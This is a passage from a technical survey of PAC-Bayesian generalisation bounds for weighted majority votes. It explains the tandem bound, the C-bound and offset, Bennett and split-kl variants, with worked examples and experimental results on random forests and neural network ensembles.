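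An analyst could certify the smaller forest and then retrain on all the data, but the certificate would not apply to the retrained forest. The out-of-bag bounds do apply to the full forest, but on eight of the 14 datasets the best of them was above 0.5, the expected error rate of a coin toss.

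## 2020: Bounds from pairs of voters that err together

By 2018 a learner could minimise the factor-two bound, which ignores how the voters' errors overlap, or use the C-bound, which is hard to estimate and minimise. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a bound that is less sharp than the C-bound but that a learner can minimise. It uses only the joint error, the probability that two voters drawn independently from ρ are both wrong.

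### Four times the joint error

On a given example, a voter drawn from ρ errs with probability W. Two voters drawn independently therefore both err with probability W². Averaging over examples gives

E[W²] = E_{h,h'∼ρ}[P(h(x) ≠ y and h'(x) ≠ y)]

The right-hand side is the joint error, written e below. Masegosa and colleagues call the underlying loss the tandem loss, because it counts an error only when both voters err. The identity holds for any number of labels, since it depends only on whether each voter is right or wrong. If both draws pick the same voter, the tandem loss is that voter's ordinary loss.

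The vote can err only where W is at least 1/2, which is where W² is at least 1/4. Markov's inequality, applied to W² instead of W, then gives the tandem bound:

R(MV_ρ) ≤ P(W² ≥ 1/4) ≤ 4E[W²] = 4e

In the running example, e is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.16 + 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.0565, so the tandem bound is 0.226. Masegosa and colleagues first found this bound another way, by looking for a simple curve that lies at or above the vote's error at every value of W. The factor-two bound uses the curve 2W, and the tandem bound uses 4W².

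| Error weight W | Share of examples | Vote's error | 2W | 4W² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 15% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 5% | 1 | 1.40 | 1.96 |
| Average | | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.226 |

An example adds less to the tandem bound than to the factor-two bound when W is below 1/2, and more when W is above 1/2. Most of the tandem bound's advantage here comes from the easy examples, where a single wrong voter adds almost nothing to it.

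In the published reviews from NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer pointed out that the tandem loss extends the joint error of Lacasse and colleagues to more than two labels. Their 2006 paper had already stated the identity above, without a proof. The same reviewer praised the step from these ideas to a bound as simple but clever.

### How the three bounds compare

Write r for the Gibbs risk and suppose that it is below 1/2. In terms of r and e, the C-bound is (e − r²)/(e − r + 1/4). Subtracting it from each of the other two bounds gives

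- 4e − C-bound = (2e − r)²/(e − r + 1/4)
- 2r − C-bound = (1 − 2r)(r/2 − e)/(e − r + 1/4)

The first difference is never negative, so the C-bound is always at least as tight as the tandem bound. The sign of the second difference depends on whether e is below r/2. When e equals r/2, all three bounds are equal.

With two labels, e = r − d/2, where d is the disagreement, so e is below r/2 exactly when d exceeds r. Bastian and colleagues state that if the Gibbs risk r is at most d, the C-bound is tightest, followed by the tandem bound and then the factor-two bound. Otherwise, the factor-two bound is tightest, followed by the C-bound and then the tandem bound.

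| Ensemble | Risk of the vote | Factor-two bound | Tandem bound | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.226 | 0.197 |
| Identical voters, all wrong on the same 10% of examples | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Three voters with risk 0.3, wrong on separate examples | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 100 independent voters with risk 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.19 |

Identical voters are the worst case for the tandem bound. Their joint error equals their Gibbs risk, so the bound is four times the true risk and twice the factor-two bound.

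With more than two labels, the test has to compare e with r/2 instead. For example, Masegosa and colleagues trained forests on Connect-4, a three-label dataset of board positions. The disagreement was 0.343 and the Gibbs risk 0.300, so the tandem bound would be tighter if there were two labels. But the joint error was 0.155, slightly more than half the Gibbs risk, so the factor-two bound was tighter.

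The last row of the table shows that, as the number of independent voters grows, the C-bound goes to zero but the tandem bound only falls to 4r², which is 0.64 here. The tandem bound is at least 4r² for any ensemble, because the mean of W² is at least the square of the mean of W. It is therefore of little use for boosted ensembles of weak voters. At a Gibbs risk of 0.45, it is at least 0.81 however much the voters disagree and however large the sample is.

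### Minimising the bound over the weights

The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem for pairs of voters, whose divergence term is 2KL(ρ‖π), bounds the joint error from the sample. In the running example, with n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and KL = 2, it gives an upper limit of 0.0687 on the joint error, which makes the tandem bound on the vote's risk 0.275. The factor-two bound is 0.385, and the joint version of the C-bound is 0.267. With KL = 100, the tandem bound is 0.46, about the same as the other two.

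For training, Masegosa and colleagues used the PAC-Bayes-λ form from Thiemann and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ and all λ between 0 and 2 at once,

R(MV_ρ) ≤ 4{ê/(1 − λ/2) + [2KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)]/[λ(1 − λ/2)n]}

Here ê is the joint error on the sample. The formula of Thiemann and colleagues gives the best λ for a given ρ, with ê in place of the empirical Gibbs risk and 2KL(ρ‖π) in place of KL(ρ‖π). In the running example the best λ is about 0.19 and the bound is 0.278, so the convenient form loosens the bound by only 0.003.

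Let L̂ be the table of joint errors on the sample, with one row and one column for each voter. For fixed λ, minimising the bound means minimising

Σ_{h,h'} ρ(h)ρ(h')L̂(h,h') + (2/(λn)) KL(ρ‖π)

At the minimum, setting the derivatives equal shows that each weight satisfies

ρ(h) ∝ π(h) exp(−λn Σ_{h'} ρ(h')L̂(h,h'))

The exponent here contains how often the voter errs together with the rest of the ensemble, whereas the corresponding rule for the factor-two bound uses the voter's own error rate. A weaker voter can therefore get a large weight if it errs on different examples from the others. Because ρ appears on both sides of the formula, the learner has to find the weights by gradient descent instead of computing them directly.

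Suppose voters A and A′ are identical with 10% error, B and C each have 12% error, and the three sets of errors do not overlap. With 10,000 examples, minimising the factor-two bound puts nearly all the weight on A and A′, and the vote errs on 10% of the sample. Equal weights do no better, since A and A′ then hold half the weight and tie the vote wherever they err. Minimising the joint error gives A and A′ about 0.19 each and B and C about 0.31 each. Voters that err together then always hold less than half the weight, so the vote makes no errors.

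The algorithm starts from equal weights and the best λ for them. It then alternates between taking gradient steps on ρ and updating λ with its formula until the bound stops improving. For fixed λ, the problem in ρ is convex if all the entries of L̂ come from the same examples, because the double sum is then the sample average of W², and W is linear in the weights. Like the version for single voters, the problem need not be convex in ρ and λ together.

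Out-of-bag estimates also break the convexity in ρ, because each entry of L̂ is computed on the examples that neither of two trees trained on, and these differ from pair to pair. Masegosa and colleagues give an example with two data points and three voters. Two of the voters each have an error rate of 0.5, but their joint error, computed on a single point that both get wrong, is 1. On a common sample, a joint error can never exceed either voter's own error rate. Splitting the weight equally between these two voters gives a value of 0.75, while putting all of it on either one gives 0.5. Because the objective is not convex, gradient descent is only guaranteed to find a local minimum, but the generalisation guarantee still holds.

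The overlaps also reduce the sample size, since n in the bound becomes the size of the smallest overlap. If the running example is a forest whose pairs of trees share about 1,350 out-of-bag examples, the tandem bound is 0.335, compared with 0.40 for the factor-two bound and 0.42 for the C-bound with separate estimates.

### Using unlabelled data

With two labels, e = r − d/2 turns the tandem bound into

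R(MV_ρ) ≤ 4r − 2d

As with the C-bound, unlabelled examples can be used to estimate d. The empirical version combines an upper limit on r from the n labelled examples with a lower limit on d from m unlabelled ones, each with failure probability δ/2. Masegosa and colleagues again chose a form with tunable parameters, λ for the Gibbs risk and a second one for the disagreement, so that a learning algorithm can minimise the bound over ρ.

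Extra unlabelled data may not help, because the bound multiplies any uncertainty about r by four. In the running example, the bound is 0.304 with a million unlabelled examples and would be 0.299 with an unlimited supply. Both are worse than the 0.275 from the labelled examples alone. Two voters err together less often than a single voter errs, so the same sample estimates the joint error more precisely. As a rule of thumb, Masegosa and colleagues expect the version with unlabelled data to give the better bound only when m exceeds n².

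Out-of-bag estimates make the comparison more even, because the Gibbs risk is then estimated from almost three times as many examples as the joint error. For the forest in the running example, a million unlabelled examples give a bound of 0.337, close to the 0.335 without them. Masegosa and colleagues tested this on the five binary datasets with more than 8,000 examples, labelling between 5% and 50% of the training data. The unlabelled examples helped most when labels were scarcest, and in most cases the plain tandem bound became tighter than the version with unlabelled examples as the labelled share grew.

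### Random forests with 100 trees

The main experiments used 17 datasets of about 3,000 to 70,000 examples each. Seven datasets had two labels and ten had 3 to 26. Masegosa and colleagues set aside 20% of each dataset for testing and trained 100 trees of unlimited depth on the rest. They computed every bound from out-of-bag examples and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. The table shows results for equally weighted trees on nine of the datasets. For the C-bound, it gives the lowest of the versions they computed.

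| Dataset | Labels | Test error | Factor-two bound | C-bound | Tandem bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 0.169 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.579 |
| Cod-RNA | 2 | 0.040 | 0.187 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.035 |
| Splice | 2 | 0.030 | 0.454 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Letter | 26 | 0.036 | 0.415 | 0.837 | 0.466 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.031 | 0.396 | 0.517 | 0.359 |
| Pendigits | 10 | 0.009 | 0.165 | 0.213 | 0.152 |
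| Sensorless | 11 | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Protein | 3 | 0.330 | above 1 | above 1 | above 1 |

The tandem bound was the tightest on five datasets and the factor-two bound on 11. On Protein, the average tree erred on 54% of the examples, so no bound of this kind could certify the vote, although the vote erred on only 33%. The tandem bound did better than the C-bounds on four of the seven binary datasets. Even where it was the best of the three, it was usually many times the test error. On MNIST, for example, the bound was 36% and the forest's test error was 3%.

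The factor-two bound is sometimes lower than the tandem bound because it is estimated from more examples. On USPS, a set of scanned digits, the forest had a joint error of 0.069 and a Gibbs risk of 0.157. Without sampling uncertainty, the tandem bound would be 0.28 and the factor-two bound 0.31. But the smallest overlap for a pair of trees had 916 examples, compared with 2,669 for a single tree, and the certified values were 0.42 for the tandem bound and 0.37 for the factor-two bound.

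Masegosa and colleagues therefore also trained each tree on half as many draws, which raised the overlaps from about 13% of the training data to about 36%. The tandem bound fell on most datasets, from 0.437 to 0.358 on Splice and from 0.579 to 0.511 on Adult, and it was now the tightest on six. The vote was usually slightly less accurate with these weaker trees. Its test error rose from 3.0% to 3.4% on Splice, though it fell from 16.9% to 16.4% on Adult.

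The more important experiment compared the vote's test error under equal weights with its error under the weights that minimise each bound. The next table gives the results.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Minimising the factor-two bound | Minimising the tandem bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.169 | 0.191 | 0.170 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.040 | 0.072 | 0.040 |
| Letter | 0.036 | 0.150 | 0.038 |
| MNIST | 0.031 | 0.160 | 0.032 |
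| Protein | 0.330 | 0.494 | 0.334 |
| Sensorless | 0.0013 | 0.0130 | 0.0012 |
| Splice | 0.030 | 0.113 | 0.030 |

As in the experiments of Lorenzen and colleagues, minimising the factor-two bound concentrated the weight on a few trees. This raised the test error on every dataset except Mushroom, where it stayed at zero. On MNIST the reweighted forest erred on 16% of the test examples, not far below the 19% of an average single tree. Minimising the tandem bound spread the weight over many trees and never raised the test error by more than half a percentage point.

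The error was higher than with equal weights on 11 datasets, mostly by tiny amounts, and lower on five, by at most 0.06 percentage points. A NeurIPS reviewer called this experiment unpromising for that reason and argued that cross-validation would choose weights better. The objection is fair for random forests, because the trees all come from the same randomised procedure and equal weights are already close to the best choice. Choosing other weights tightens the bound without improving the classifier.

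### Neural networks: training for diversity

A set of neural networks offers more room for improvement, because a learner can change the voters as well as their weights. Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, started by rewriting the tandem bound in a form that names diversity explicitly. For any number of labels,

R(MV_ρ) ≤ 4(r − D), where D = E[W(1 − W)]

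D is the probability that the first of two drawn voters is wrong and the second is right. With two labels, D is half the disagreement, and in the running example it is 0.1185. Similar bounds, with a factor of 1 instead of 4, hold for the squared error and the cross-entropy loss of ensembles that average their members' outputs. For the squared error, the bound is an equality, which has been known since 1994.

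The factor of 4 is a worst case. Ortega and colleagues found the bound quite loose on their networks, and plotted r − D without the factor to suggest that a smaller constant might be possible. In the running example r − D is 0.0565, close to the true risk of 0.05. But r − D is not a valid bound, because if W is exactly 1/2 on every example, r − D is 0.25 and the vote always errs under the convention for ties.

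They then compared ensembles of four networks trained separately, each from a random starting point, with ensembles of four trained together by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound that rewards diversity. They used a small network to predict wine quality, and LeNet5 and the larger ResNet20 to classify photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Joint training gave more diverse and more accurate ensembles for the small network and for LeNet5. For ResNet20 it added little diversity, and the ensembles were no better than separately trained ones, and sometimes worse.

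The reason is that a large network fits its training examples almost perfectly, so its training error is close to zero. Because D can never exceed r (W(1 − W) is at most W), the measured diversity must be close to zero too. The diversity term then has almost no influence on training. Separately trained networks still differ on new images because they reach different solutions from different starting points, and the ensemble needs this diversity.

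### Neural networks: choosing the weights afterwards

Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, avoided this problem by keeping the trained networks fixed and optimising only their voting weights, on data not used to train any of the networks. The tandem bound then holds for the weighted vote, whereas bounds that also guide the networks' training are no longer valid. Because every pair of networks shares the same held-out examples, the optimisation problem is also convex in ρ for fixed λ.

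They used four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the IMDB film reviews and EyePACS, which contains retina photographs for detecting diabetic eye disease. For each one they trained between 10 and 50 networks, built ensembles from random subsets of them and repeated this five times. They chose the weights on half of the usual test set, measured accuracy on the other half, swapped the halves and averaged. Most ensembles also included earlier versions of each network, saved during training. The table gives their accuracies and accuracy guarantees as risks.

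| Network and dataset | Test error, optimised vote | Certified risk, equal weights | Certified risk, optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM, IMDB | 0.126 | 0.424 | 0.406 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.575 | 0.257 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 0.045 | 0.441 | 0.208 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.206 | 0.167 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 0.209 | 1 | 0.873 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.171 | 0.828 | 0.723 |
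| ResNet50, EyePACS | 0.088 | 0.314 | 0.305 |

Much of the tightening comes from dropping weak saved versions. In another set of ResNet20 ensembles, which had a fixed training budget and contained only finished networks, the certified risk was 0.282 with either weighting.

The effect on accuracy was similar to that in random forests. When the ensemble contained only the final network from each training run, optimised and equal weights gave errors within 0.1 percentage points of each other. Optimising the weights made a difference when the ensemble also contained saved versions of uneven quality. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, adding the saved versions with equal weights raised the error from 20.6% to 22.0%, and optimising the weights brought it back to 20.7%. The largest gain was on IMDB, where the networks trained with a learning rate that repeatedly fell and restarted. With optimised weights,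 the final versions of eight networks gave an error of 25.9%, and including ten saved versions of each reduced it to 12.6%. Minimising the factor-two bound instead put all the weight on a single network.

Hauptvogel and Igel acknowledge that the comparison favours the optimised weights, because equal weights need no held-out data and those examples could have been used for training. Bagging avoids the need for a separate held-out set by leaving some examples out of each network's training data, but it lowered accuracy throughout. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, it raised the error of the optimised vote from 20.9% to 23.2%. The bound is also looser than one from an ordinary test set. A fixed vote that errs on 3.4% of 5,000 new images, half as many as in the CIFAR test set, has a certified risk of at most 4.1%, while the tandem bound for the Wide ResNet ensemble on CIFAR-10 is 16.7%.

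### When voting helps at all

When there are two labels, the ratio of disagreement to Gibbs risk, d/r, determines which bound is tighter. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *When are ensembles really effective?* that this ratio also predicts how much voting helps, measured as the share of the average voter's error that the vote removes, (r − R(MV_ρ))/r. In the running example, d/r is 1.35 and the vote removes 71% of the average voter's error.

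Their theory adds one assumption, called competence. An ensemble is competent if, for every t between 0 and 1/2,

P(t ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

Narrow wins for the correct label must therefore be at least as common as equally narrow losses. The running example meets this condition, but the three voters that err in pairs do not, because W is either 0 or 2/3. Their majority vote is wrong more often than any one of them.

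Competence removes a factor of two from both Markov bounds. It implies that examples with W below 1/2 contribute at least as much to the average of W as the remaining examples contribute to the average of 1 − W. Since W + (1 − W) = 1, the Gibbs risk is at least the probability that W is at least 1/2, and therefore at least the vote's risk. The same argument with 2W² in place of W shows that the vote's risk is at most 2e, because 2W² + 2(1 − W)² is always at least 1. In the running example, the two bounds fall from 0.35 and 0.226 to 0.175 and 0.113.

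These are not certificates, because competence depends on the true distribution of W, which the user does not know. Theisen and colleagues checked competence on held-out data for several kinds of ensembles, including random forests and neural networks, and found that it held broadly.

For a competent ensemble with two labels, the share of error that the vote removes lies between d/r − 1 and d/r. Experiments confirmed a nearly linear relationship between this share and d/r. The correlation was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings and about 0.8 in the other two, both on a thyroid-disease dataset.

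The ratio depended strongly on whether the individual models fitted their training data perfectly. For ensembles of five ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of networks with zero training error. For simpler models built on random features, the benefit of voting peaked at the size where the models first reached zero training error, then declined as the models grew. On each of seven small language tasks, ensembles of 25 copies of the large language model BERT, adapted to the task, had a ratio below 1, and voting helped little. For the tasks with two labels, a ratio below 1 makes the factor-two bound tighter than both the tandem bound and the C-bound.

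Decision trees behave differently because a tree stops growing once it has no training errors left. In the random forests that Theisen and colleagues trained, the benefit of voting rose with tree size and then levelled off. The forests of Masegosa and colleagues fit the same pattern across datasets. The ratio was 0.84 on Adult, where voting removed 19% of the average tree's error, 1.22 on Cod-RNA, where it removed 52%, and 1.43 on Splice, where it removed 83%.

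## 2021 to 2022: Bounds that use the variance and can still be minimised

By 2020, both bounds that go beyond the mean of W had drawbacks. The C-bound is at least as tight as the tandem bound when the true quantities are known, but it is a ratio, which makes it hard to estimate and minimise. The tandem bound is easy to minimise, but it leaves out the mean of W and therefore the variance. Two papers from 2021 addressed this, one by minimising the ratio directly and the other by rewriting it.

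### Minimising the C-bound directly

MinCq minimises the C-bound on the sample and carries no useful guarantee. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* introduced three algorithms that instead minimise a valid upper limit on the C-bound, so each returns a vote together with a guarantee. They differ in how they estimate the unknown quantities:

- The square-root version bounds the Gibbs risk and the disagreement separately, with McAllester's form of the PAC-Bayes theorem.
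- The kl version does the same with the tighter kl form.
- The joint version bounds the disagreement and the joint error together, as Lacasse and colleagues had done.

In the running example, the square-root version gives a guarantee of 0.370, compared with 0.338 for the kl version and 0.267 for the joint version.

All three algorithms adjust ρ by gradient descent. One obstacle is that the C-bound applies only if the Gibbs risk is below 1/2. When the certified Gibbs risk is higher, the empirical bound equals 1 for all nearby weights, so the gradient is zero and the search cannot move. The algorithms therefore add a penalty on a, the certified Gibbs risk minus 1/2:

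- −(1/t) ln(−a) if a ≤ −1/t²
- ta − (1/t) ln(1/t²) + 1/t otherwise

An ordinary logarithmic penalty is infinite for positive a, but this one continues as a straight line, so it always has a usable gradient. With t = 100, as in the experiments, the penalty is 0.02 at a certified Gibbs risk of 0.4 and 10.1 at 0.6.

The kl version also needs the gradient of a limit that has no formula. The limit p solves kl(q‖p) = ψ, where q is the sample value and ψ the right-hand side of the theorem. A bisection search finds p, and differentiating the equation gives

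∂p/∂ψ = 1/[(1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p]

For the Gibbs risk in the running example, this derivative is about 8.8. Raising KL(ρ‖π) by 1 raises ψ by 0.0001, which raises the certified Gibbs risk by about 0.0009.

For the current weights, the joint version first finds the worst pair of joint error and disagreement, the one that gives the largest C-bound among all pairs the theorem allows. It then holds this pair fixed and moves the weights to increase the kl divergence between the sample values and the pair, so that the theorem comes closer to excluding it. The next round starts from a new worst pair. Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for holding the worst pair fixed, requires a function that is differentiable everywhere, which this one is not. The procedure nevertheless caused no trouble in practice.

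The experiments used 16 binary classification datasets. Half of each training set was used to train 100 decision trees, and the other half to set their weights. The comparison included MinCq, the tandem bound, the factor-two bound and CB-Boost, a boosting method that greedily minimises the C-bound on the sample. For MinCq and CB-Boost, the bound in the table is the joint C-bound computed on the final majority vote.

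| What the algorithm minimises | Mean test error | Mean bound |
|---|---|---|
| C-bound, square-root version | 0.062 | 0.526 |
| C-bound, kl version | 0.065 | 0.434 |
| C-bound, joint version | 0.059 | 0.378 |
| C-bound on the sample (CB-Boost) | 0.061 | 0.405 |
| C-bound on the sample (MinCq) | 0.078 | 0.925 |
| Tandem bound | 0.059 | 0.393 |
| Factor-two bound | 0.083 | 0.313 |

The joint version was the best of the three new algorithms, but its advantage over the tandem bound is doubtful. Its mean bound is lower only because of three small datasets on which both bounds are close to 0.8 or higher. On one of these, Heart, the tandem bound is 1.19 and therefore vacuous. The tandem bound was lower on 12 of the 16 datasets, and the mean test errors are equal. CB-Boost came close to both without minimising a guarantee. MinCq did poorly partly because it is slow, so on the large datasets it was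 trained on only 400 examples.

### Rewriting the bound without the ratio

Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021), in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*, avoided the ratio by stopping one step earlier in the proof of the C-bound. For any number μ below 1/2, called the offset here,

R(MV_ρ) ≤ P(W ≥ 1/2) ≤ E[(W − μ)²]/(1/2 − μ)²

Where W is at least 1/2, W − μ is at least 1/2 − μ, so the ratio (W − μ)²/(1/2 − μ)² is at least 1. Elsewhere the ratio is at least 0, so averaging over examples gives the inequality. The proof of the C-bound uses the same step but then substitutes the best offset, which puts the variance into the denominator. Here the denominator depends only on μ, which the learner knows.

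With μ = 0 the inequality is the tandem bound. The best offset is

μ* = E[W] − Var(W)/(1/2 − E[W]) = (r/2 − e)/(1/2 − r)

where r is the Gibbs risk and e the joint error. Inserting μ* recovers the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality and therefore the C-bound. In the running example μ* is about 0.095 and the bound is 0.197.

| Error weight W | Share of examples | 4W² (μ = 0) | (W − μ)²/(1/2 − μ)² (μ = 0.095) |
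|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| 0.4 | 15% | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 5% | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Average | | 0.226 | 0.197 |

The offset moves the lowest point of the curve to where most of the examples lie, so the single wrong vote on each easy example adds almost no penalty. It also slightly raises the penalty on the examples that the majority vote gets wrong.

The best offset, μ*, is positive when the joint error is below half the Gibbs risk, which is also when the tandem bound is tighter than the factor-two bound. When μ* is negative, the factor-two bound is tighter than both the tandem bound and the bound that uses the offset.

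### Estimating the new bound

The numerator expands to e − 2μr + μ², so one way to estimate the bound is to estimate e and r separately. This requires an upper limit on the joint error e, and either a lower limit on the Gibbs risk r if μ is positive or an upper limit on r if μ is negative. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem gives these limits, each with failure probability δ/2. Because the inequality in μ always holds, the learner can tune μ on the same sample without loosening the bound.

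The new bound can lose its advantage over the tandem bound when there are few examples to estimate from. In the running example, the new bound is 0.274 and the tandem bound is 0.275 with 10,000 examples. With a million examples, they are 0.207 and 0.231. In the forest version of the example, pairs of trees share only 1,350 out-of-bag examples, and the best μ is zero. The new bound is then 0.341, slightly worse than the tandem bound's 0.335, because it has to divide δ between two estimates.

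To train an ensemble, Wu and colleagues used the same alternating procedure as for the tandem bound but replaced the kl limits with PAC-Bayes-λ relaxations. The offset starts at zero, and each round also updates it using a formula for its best value.

The objective contains the joint error minus 2μ times the Gibbs risk, where μ is the offset. If two weightings have the same joint error, a positive μ favours the one whose voters are individually weaker, because their errors overlap less. A negative μ penalises the voters' individual errors as well as their joint errors.

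### The tandem loss with an offset

Estimating e and r separately assumes the worst for both at once, so Wu and colleagues also tried to estimate the numerator in one piece. They defined the tandem loss with an offset, which for two voters h and h′ is

(1[h is wrong] − μ)(1[h′ is wrong] − μ)

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Its mean over examples and over pairs of voters drawn from ρ is E[(W − μ)²], exactly the numerator. It takes three values: (1 − μ)² if both voters are wrong, −μ(1 − μ) if one is, and μ² if neither is.

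The kl theorem is not well suited to such a loss, because it uses only the mean and ignores the variance. Wu and colleagues therefore proved the PAC-Bayes-Bennett inequality, named after Bennett's classical inequality for sums of random variables with known variance. Let φ(x) = exp(x) − x − 1, and consider any loss whose values lie in an interval of length b. Write L(h) for the mean loss of voter h, L̂(h) for its sample average and V(h) for its variance. For a fixed γ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ at once,

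E_ρ[L(h)] ≤ E_ρ[L̂(h)] + [φ(γb)/(γb²)] E_ρ[V(h)] + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/(γn)

The proof follows the same route as the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem and differs only in the exponential moment. Let Z be L(h) minus the loss on one random example. Then Z has mean zero and is at most b. The ratio φ(u)/u² never decreases as u grows, so

exp(γZ) ≤ 1 + γZ + Z²φ(γb)/b²

Averaging removes the middle term. Since 1 + x ≤ exp(x), the mean of exp(γZ) is at most exp[V(h)φ(γb)/b²]. For n independent examples these factors multiply, so the mean of

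exp{γn[L(h) − L̂(h)] − nV(h)φ(γb)/b²}

is at most 1. Averaging over the prior, Markov's inequality and change of measure then give the result.

The bound of 1 on the exponential moment replaces the 2√n of the kl theorem, so the term ln(2√n) disappears, but the variance is unknown and γ must be fixed in advance. Seldin and four co-authors had proved a similar inequality in 2012, based on Bernstein's inequality. Its coefficient on the variance was (e − 2)γ ≈ 0.72γ, where e here is the base of the natural logarithm, and it held only for γ up to 1/b. Bennett's coefficient approaches γ/2 for small γ and has no such restriction, so the newer inequality is always at least as tight.

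To use it on a vote, Wu and colleagues applied it to pairs of voters, which makes the divergence 2KL(ρ‖π). They bounded the variance from the sample with Tolstikhin and Seldin's 2013 PAC-Bayes inequality, which has its own parameter λ that must also be fixed in advance. To tune both parameters, they chose a grid of values for each, with neighbouring values 5% apart, and divided δ among all the combinations. They found no formula for the best μ, so they searched 400 values between −0.5 and 0.5.

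These precautions loosen the bound considerably. For 10,000 examples, the two grids have about 7,000 combinations, which adds about 9 to the numerator of the complexity term. That is more than twice what the divergence adds in the running example, where the resulting bound is about 0.27, no real improvement on the tandem bound.

### Where the new bounds fell short

Wu and colleagues first compared the bounds on random forests with 100 fully grown trees, using out-of-bag examples on 16 datasets. The version that estimates e and r separately was lower than the tandem bound on only four datasets, and the difference was small throughout. The Bennett version was looser than the tandem bound on all 16, for example 0.112 against 0.035 on Mushroom and 0.656 against 0.408 on Splice.

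The fitted offset was negative on 14 of the 16 forests, although on most of them the joint error on the sample was below half the Gibbs risk, which should make the offset positive. The likely cause is that the out-of-bag sets overlap little, which adds a large allowance to the joint error.

The second comparison used seven classifiers: linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression, naive Bayes, a decision tree and three versions of nearest neighbours. These differ much more in quality than the trees of a forest, so the weights matter more. The next table gives the weighted vote's test error, followed by the bound after the slash.

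| Dataset | Equal weights, error only | Factor-two bound | Tandem bound | Offset, separate estimates | Offset, Bennett |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cod-RNA | 0.071 | 0.064 / 0.145 | 0.055 / 0.216 | 0.055 / 0.215 | 0.058 / 0.245 |
| Connect-4 | 0.204 | 0.243 / 0.516 | 0.199 / 0.727 | 0.199 / 0.673 | 0.202 / 0.711 |
| Letter | 0.069 | 0.067 / 0.159 | 0.054 / 0.268 | 0.054 / 0.263 | 0.053 / 0.315 |
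| MNIST | 0.036 | 0.035 / 0.081 | 0.030 / 0.139 | 0.030 / 0.138 | 0.030 / 0.157 |
| Protein | 0.349 | 0.325 / 0.694 | 0.318 / 1 | 0.325 / 0.908 | 0.319 / 1 |
| Splice | 0.106 | 0.077 / 0.236 | 0.075 / 0.477 | 0.077 / 0.461 | 0.069 / 0.677 |

Here the version with separate estimates was tighter than the tandem bound on 11 of 17 datasets. Unlike in the forests, choosing the weights improved the vote. Minimising the tandem bound gave a lower test error than equal weights on 15 datasets. Minimising the factor-two bound gave almost the same error as picking the best single classifier.

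The optimisation was not always reliable. On Sensorless, which has 11 classes, the version with separate estimates had a mean test error of 10.9% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 27.6 percentage points. The mean for the tandem bound was 2.1%. Nine runs with errors of about 2% and one with an error of about 90% would produce the figures for the version with separate estimates.

### Splitting a three-valued loss into yes-or-no parts

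Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, traced the weakness of the Bennett version to the way it estimates the variance. It applies one inequality to the variance and another to the mean, and each step loosens the bound.

The kl inequality has the opposite problem. It is very tight for a yes-or-no variable, whose variance follows from its mean. For a variable with three values, it gives the same limit as for a yes-or-no variable with the same mean and extremes, which has the largest possible variance. For example, if 100 draws from the values −1, 0 and 1 contain five −1s, five 1s and 90 zeros, the kl inequality at δ = 0.05, applied after rescaling the values to the interval from 0 to 1, gives an upper limit of 0.24 on the original mean. It would give the same limit for 50 draws of −1 and 50 of 1.

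Wu and Seldin write the variable in terms of two yes-or-no variables. If Z takes the values z₁ < z₂ < z₃, then

Z = z₂ + (z₃ − z₂)·1[Z = z₃] − (z₂ − z₁)·1[Z = z₁]

An upper kl limit on the probability of z₃ and a lower kl limit on the probability of z₁, each with failure probability δ/2, then give an upper limit on the mean of Z. With 100 draws as above, the limits are 0.132 and 0.011, so the mean is at most 0.12, half the kl limit. If half the draws are −1 and half are 1, the split gives a slightly looser limit, 0.27 instead of 0.24. The inequality also holds for other bounded variables, with a cut point in place of z₂, but it may not be a good choice for them.

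The PAC-Bayes version bounds the ρ-average of each part with the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem, replacing ln(2√n/δ) with ln(4√n/δ). For the tandem loss with a positive offset it becomes very simple. The highest value occurs when both voters are wrong and the lowest when exactly one is. Writing s for the probability that exactly one is wrong, the numerator is

E[(W − μ)²] = μ² + (1 − 2μ)e − μs

so the bound needs an upper limit on e and a lower limit on s. With two labels, s is the disagreement. In the running example the upper limit on e is 0.069 and the lower limit on s is 0.216, and the best offset, about 0.06, gives a bound of 0.266. The tandem bound is 0.275 and the joint C-bound 0.267. The improvement over estimating e and r separately comes from replacing the Gibbs risk, which partly repeats the joint error, with a quantity that does not.

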